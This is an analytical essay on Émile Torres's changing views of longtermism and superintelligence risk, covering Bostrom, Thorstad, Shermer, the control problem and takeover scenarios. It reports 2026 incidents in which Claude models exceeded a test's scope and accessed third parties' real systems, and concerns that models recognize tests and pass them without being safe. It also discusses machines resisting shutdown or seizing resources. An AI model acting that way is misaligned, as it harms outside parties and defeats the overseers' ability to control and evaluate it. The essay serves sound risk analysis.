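If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible simulated lives, or 10²³ biological ones. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the biological loss is about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second, which fits Bostrom's "over ten trillion". The simulated loss is 3 × 10²⁸ per second, so his figure of 10²⁹ is about three times too high. The difference hardly matters when the inputs are this uncertain, and Bostrom says that the exact numbers aren't the point.

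Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reaching them a few decades late loses very little compared with never reaching them. If the good future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, and raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains about as much. This is why he claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

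On the same assumptions, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would do more good than saving everyone on earth from a disaster that humanity would have survived anyway. A millionth of a percentage point is one hundred-millionth, and that fraction of 10²³ lives is 10¹⁵, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive now.

### How Torres turned against it

Two years after the 2017 book, Torres (2019), in *Facing disaster*, still measured the great dangers of the century by the expected value that could be lost. Torres took a different attitude in a comment on Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, linking to a critique of the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk. In 2021 Torres published essays against longtermism in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. In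 the *Aeon* essay, they described themselves as a former longtermist who had written a book defending the general idea, and called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

Torres's deepest disagreement is with the claim that it is better for a good life to exist than not to. If nobody is born after an extinction, nobody misses out. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Torres sorts the possible positions into a few families in *Human Extinction* (2023) and applies them to extinction caused by machines in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). On "further-loss" views, extinction is bad partly because of everything that would never exist afterward. On "equivalence" views, it is only as bad as the way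 it comes about. On a third family of views, our extinction would be good.

The contrast with 2015 is clearest in Torres's use of the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres accepted Parfit's reason, that only the second war closes off the future, and added that a permanent tyranny could also do so. By the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025), Torres no longer saw such a discontinuity. With 8 billion people, the second war would kill 80 million more than the first, which Torres considered dreadful but not a different kind of event. Torres concluded that preventing extinction shouldn't have strong priority over work on global poverty, climate change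 or factory farming.

Longtermists have a good reply to Narveson. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. If a possible person's misery is a reason not to create them, it is hard to explain why their happiness would be no reason to create them. Strict neutrality also causes trouble for people who care about the climate. Energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes which people exist. Someone born in 2200 into a ruined climate can't complain of being worse off, because under a better policy they would never have been born. Bostrom mentions this consequence in a footnote. Torres can answer that harm to whoever exists still matters, but that answer needs a theory, and population ethics, the study of such questions, has no generally accepted one.

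Bostrom argued that extinction would still matter to someone who rejects the value of possible lives and cares only about people who do or will exist. Sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then living, a loss he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be a very important cause for such a person, but not an overriding one. Torres ended up close to this view. Bostrom added that such a person might also want faster progress, in case people already alive could live to enjoy the settled universe.

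Torres also objects to the kind of future the argument promises. According to Farsight, a futures magazine, Torres describes the ideas they group as TESCREAL in terms of radical abundance, immortality, space settlement and a civilization of "trillions of trillions of people". On that description, humanity's "potential" is one particular vision of the future that most people have never endorsed. This criticism seems right about Bostrom's four classes, which depend on technological maturity, and about the 10³⁸ simulated minds.

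The argument from possible lives doesn't depend on the transhumanist dream, though. Bostrom says that the value could include meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. The argument doesn't depend on settling space either. Beard and Torres cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years on earth. That is more than 60,000 times the present population, and 1% of it is 5 trillion lives. So someone who finds transhumanism repellent but agrees that good future lives count would still have to accept most of the conclusion.

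Torres also worries about what people might do if they believed the argument. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that for humanity as a whole, even the worst disasters so far, including both world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he added that they were tragic for those affected. Torres fears that anyone who thinks this way will neglect the poor and might excuse terrible acts for the sake of a future paradise. Torres is objecting to the rule that we should always do what has the best expected result.

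Longtermists reply that they needn't accept that rule. A person can give the far future great weight and still refuse to kill or deceive for it. They also complained that Torres had quoted Bostrom selectively. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and Torres's essay left out the words about utilitarians. The complaint is partly fair, since those words limit the claim to one moral theory. But *Astronomical Waste* also argues that many other moral views lead to a similar conclusion, so Torres wasn't wrong to see a wider ambition in it. Once a longtermist adds firm limits on what we may do, or gives present people special weight, it is no longer obvious that a small cut in existential risk beats most other causes.

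### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a problem that doesn't depend on population ethics. Longtermists tend to believe both that existential risk is high and that the expected future is enormous. If the risk stays high, these beliefs conflict, because humanity probably won't last long enough to have an enormous future.

In the simplest model, every century we survive has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and adding up all the centuries gives an expected value of:

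*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk were the same in every century, humanity would survive five centuries on average.

| Risk in every century | Expected centuries survived | Value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 6 years |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 10 years |
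| 1 in 100 | 99 | 100 years |

The last column gives the value in years of life as it is now, and the top figure is far from Bostrom's 10 million. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth exactly one century in every row, because the same danger returns in the next. A single percentage point is therefore worth less when the risk is high, so pessimism about the risk doesn't strengthen the case for working on it in the way one might expect.

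If settlers spread through space at a steady speed, the value of each century might increase with the cube of time. Even then, at a constant risk of one in six per century, the whole expected future would be worth only about 5,400 centuries like this one.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the present is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face, and longtermists call such a period a "time of perils". Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every century after that. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would then be worth 10,000 years without growth. To reach Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, the later risk would have to fall to about one in 10 million per century and stay there.

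So the argument needs a reason to expect extraordinary safety soon, and Thorstad doubts that longtermists have found a good one. The most common suggestion is settling other planets. This would protect humanity from an asteroid, and probably from a war or pandemic confined to one world, but not from a hostile superintelligence that could travel as far as we could.

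## Superintelligence as a risk

Torres's case for fearing a superintelligence doesn't depend on the machine being hostile. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site. The builders have nothing against ants. They want houses, the ants want tunnels, and only the builders have bulldozers. The full argument goes roughly like this:

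1. People may build a machine far more intelligent than any human.
2. High intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it.
3. For most goals, it helps to gain resources and to avoid a shutdown.
4. Human values are hard to specify, so the machine's goals will probably differ from ours.
5. A superintelligence would then have both a reason to act against our interests and the power to succeed.

### Goals, resources and values

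The usual example for the second step is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Being brilliant at chemistry and finance would help it make more paperclips but give it no reason to pursue any other goal. It also wouldn't need a robot body. Torres suggests it could act through laboratory equipment, satellites and the global economy.

The Bulletin article relies on the third step without stating it. The ants die because houses take up land, and they would have been safe from a species that only wanted to write poetry. In the 2025 paper on extinction by superintelligence, Torres calls this idea by its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that many different final goals lead to the same few intermediate ones, such as greater intelligence, self-preservation and resources. The paperclip machine can use more steel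 and electricity. It also can't make paperclips after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. But the thesis is about what would be useful, which depends on the final goal. A machine that wanted exactly 100 paperclips, for example, would gain little from a second steel mill.

Torres illustrates the fourth step with a self-driving car. If you tell it only to get you to the airport as quickly as possible, you may arrive covered in vomit, with the police behind you. You would have to tell it not to run anyone over, not to cut through farm fields, and so on. Torres adds that getting 90% of our values right may not be enough, since getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Philosophers might therefore have to settle what our values should be before machines reach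 human level.

I would be a strange coincidence if values worked exactly like phone numbers.

The comparison works only if an almost correct answer is useless, which is true of phone numbers but not of recipes. People with somewhat different values live together all the time, although it helps that none of them is vastly more powerful than the rest.

The control problem is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want, or at least keep it from doing harm. It was the main subject of the second half of Torres's interview with Physical Attraction (2017). The two broad approaches are to limit what the machine can do, for example by keeping it offline and within reach of an off switch, and to shape its goals. Torres uses speed to argue against the first approach, and the fourth step makes the second look hard.

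By Torres's calculation, a simulated human brain could earn a PhD in under five minutes. This assumes the brain runs a million times faster than ours, so that eight years pass in about 4.2 minutes. The 2025 paper goes further and describes a machine so fast that a person reaching for its plug would seem to take centuries. That would require a speed-up of several hundred million times for a ten-second reach. At a million times human speed, the same reach would seem to last about four months, which is still a long time to plan. But experiments, deliveries and chemical reactions would take as long as ever, which limits what fast thinking can achieve by itself.

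### The exchange with Michael Shermer

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, thought these fears were mistaken. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I*, a column for Scientific American, gives four reasons:

- A disaster requires a long chain of events, and any broken link prevents it.
- AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to build in checks.
- The fears rest on a false analogy between human and artificial intelligence. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sees in them "a parochial alpha-male psychology".
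- A machine that "wants" something must have emotions, and would then live in a world where we could punish it for behaving badly.

He adds that no apocalyptic prediction has come true so far. A longer version in Skeptic, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, divides the more excitable commentators into "AI Utopians" and "AI Dystopians". Torres replied that the supposed dystopians, including Bostrom, also expect wonderful things from a superintelligence with the right values. In the same issue of Skeptic, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (Graves, 2017) similarly argues that the general problem-solving ability that would make such a machine a valuable ally could also make it a dangerous adversary.

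Torres argues convincingly that a machine can be dangerous without having emotions. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle can wreck a city street without feeling anything. A better example, which Torres takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, is a heat-seeking missile, because it corrects its course when the target moves. "Wanting" in this sense means only that a system keeps steering toward some result.

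Torres and Pinker disagree less than they seem to. In the passage Torres quotes, Pinker says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very close to the second step of Torres's argument. Pinker concludes that a machine needn't want to dominate us, while Torres concludes that it needn't want to spare us, and both conclusions follow. The two disagree over whether power would be useful to a machine with some unrelated goal, and Torres never argues in the reply that it would be.

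Shermer later added another argument from Pinker, in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be clever enough to rewire brains and still cause havoc by misunderstanding us. This weakens the example of the car, since a system able to plan the trip should realize that you don't want to arrive sick. But it doesn't apply to a machine that, like a con artist, understands perfectly what we want and has other goals.

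On speed, Torres replied that cars can't design better cars but AIs can design better AIs, so each improvement could speed up the next until progress became explosive. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If each round of redesign makes the system 10% better, its ability doubles in a little over seven rounds. If the first round adds 10% but the percentage gain halves each round after that, the system never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Torres's reply is enough to answer anyone who is sure there will be plenty of time, because it shows that a sudden rise is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

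Torres didn't answer Shermer's argument about the chain of events. Shermer borrows the chain from the engineer Alan Winfield, and it has five links: we build human-level AI, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and we fail to pull the plug. If each link had a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole chain would have a 3% chance. At 90% each, it would have a 59% chance. Counting the links therefore shows very little without some idea of the odds. Eight years later, in a footnote to the 2025 paper, Torres made much the same argument as Shermer. Torres dismissed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, as mostly science fiction, because every added detail makes a story less likely to be true.

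Torres ends the Bulletin article by admitting that superintelligence "could very well turn out to be an over-hyped risk". Shermer's arguments don't refute that modest position. But Torres also agrees with Bostrom in the article that the "default outcome" would be doom, and the article comes nowhere near establishing this.

### Superintelligence as a remedy

Torres warned about superintelligence but also came to see it as a way out of other dangers. The 2019 chapter on governance starts from the problem that destructive technology is available to many agents and also weakens the states that would have to watch them. Torres concluded that the only plausible escape was a "supersingleton", a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract". This gave Torres a new reason to work on the control problem, since solving it would remove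 one danger and protect against many others.

The proposal assumes that someone will solve the control problem before the destructive technology spreads, and solve it well enough to trust the resulting machine with the whole world. It also assumes that the machine will be extremely accurate at identifying dangerous people. To wrongly accuse fewer than 1,000 people out of 8 billion, it would need a false positive rate below one in 8 million.

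People can usually resist or replace a government that breaks the social contract, but nobody could do that to a superintelligent ruler far more capable than everyone else combined. If the ruler's values were slightly wrong, or if a small group had chosen them, the result could be a permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

The trade also looks poor on Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI. All the other risks together would then come to roughly one in 15. A superintelligence that eliminated all of them would not be worth building unless its makers could first reduce its own risk to well below one in 15. So Torres's argument supports research on controlling superintelligence much better than it supports building it.

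### Evidence from AI systems in 2026

In 2017 Torres and Shermer had to argue mostly from analogies. By late 2026 people could examine highly capable systems, some of which had misbehaved outside the laboratory.

In one case, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

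Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

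These incidents are some evidence for the second and third steps. The models were capable enough to break into real systems, but that ability didn't keep them within the limits their testers intended. Gaining access to other people's computers while working on a task also resembles, on a small scale, what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Some explanations are less alarming. For example, a model may have mistakenly believed it was in a simulation. None of the incidents amounts to a lasting plan to gain power, and going from overreach in a hacking test to a machine that would disempower humanity still requires an inference.

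Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue the wrong goals in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

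METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Torres's idea of a feedback loop therefore has more support than it had in 2017, and Shermer's claim about slow progress now looks wrong. It is still unknown whether the loop would lead to superintelligence.

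Shermer also expected people to notice trouble in time, which depends on tests that work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to seize control. A model could score well on a company's tests because it is safe or because training taught it to pass them.

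### If a superintelligence killed everyone

In a 2025 paper, Torres asks why extinction by superintelligence would be bad. In the main scenario, a machine improves itself until it can manipulate the world in ways we can't understand. Everyone dies within a week, and the machine uses the atoms in our bodies for its own purposes. In other versions, the machine kills everyone instantly, or persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity peacefully dies out over 120 years.

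Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be bad. The three families of views differ over what else matters:

| How humanity ends | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week of violent death | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Terrible, and the lost future makes it far worse | A terrible process, followed by an improvement |
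| Instant, painless death | Bad only if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, whatever death does to the person | Usually a wrongful killing, followed by an improvement |
| Free choice to have no children | Not bad | A colossal loss | Good, or at least better than continuing |

Some further-loss theorists would regret losses other than trillions of future digital people, such as the end of art, jokes and friendship, or the unfinished work of science. The philosopher Günther Anders thought the dead would die a second time, because nobody would be left to remember them. Those who would accept the machine as our descendant might not call the event extinction, and Torres compares it, on their definition, to genocide rather than the murder of all humanity.

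Some pro-extinctionists think existence is bad in itself, some point to the amount of misery in the world, and others object to what humans do to the rest of nature. Most reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, would accept extinction only if people brought it about by choosing to stop having children.

Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications" and has some sympathy for all three pro-extinctionist arguments, but doesn't accept their conclusion. Torres also thinks that the last generation could suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, since nobody could comfort them by saying it wasn't the end of the world. This gives an equivalence theorist a reason to treat extinction as somewhat special, but only if people know it is coming, which they wouldn't in a sudden attack.

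The equivalence view still gives strong reasons to prevent such a disaster. With 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Someone can reject longtermism completely and still think AI safety is urgent, if the danger is real and the work reduces it.

### Torres on AI in 2026

Torres now doubts that superintelligence is as dangerous as the best-known people warning about it believe. The 2025 paper says Torres is "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" stance, but it still lists superintelligence as a possible source of extinction. Torres also talks more about harms that don't require superintelligence. *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) identifies environmental damage, social disruption and the capture of public policy. The July 2026 essay in The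 Nation on merging with AI warns that people are getting used to a push to digitize the whole world, "including humanity itself".

Torres has entirely abandoned the idea of a friendly machine ruler. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) attacks *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and others in which people willingly hand all power to "virtuous" superintelligences. The plan closely resembles the supersingleton of 2019, but Torres now objects that its supporters haven't thought about how the transition would happen when almost nobody wants it. Torres claims that about 8.3 billion people, the entire world population, oppose a takeover by AI. This is rhetoric and not a survey result, but consent is a real problem for any such plan. Torres hypothesizes that war might result, but personally supports only debate and persuasion.

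Much of Torres's concern has shifted from superintelligence itself to the people who want to build it. The essay begins with a post in which Elon Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for "a biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start up its successor. Torres also calls the writer Scott Alexander a pro-extinctionist, although in the quoted passage Alexander says only that scientists should have time to solve alignment and that a permanent ban would be a mistake. The label depends on counting the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by posthumans as extinction, even when people choose it freely, and by that standard Torres was a pro-extinctionist in 2016.
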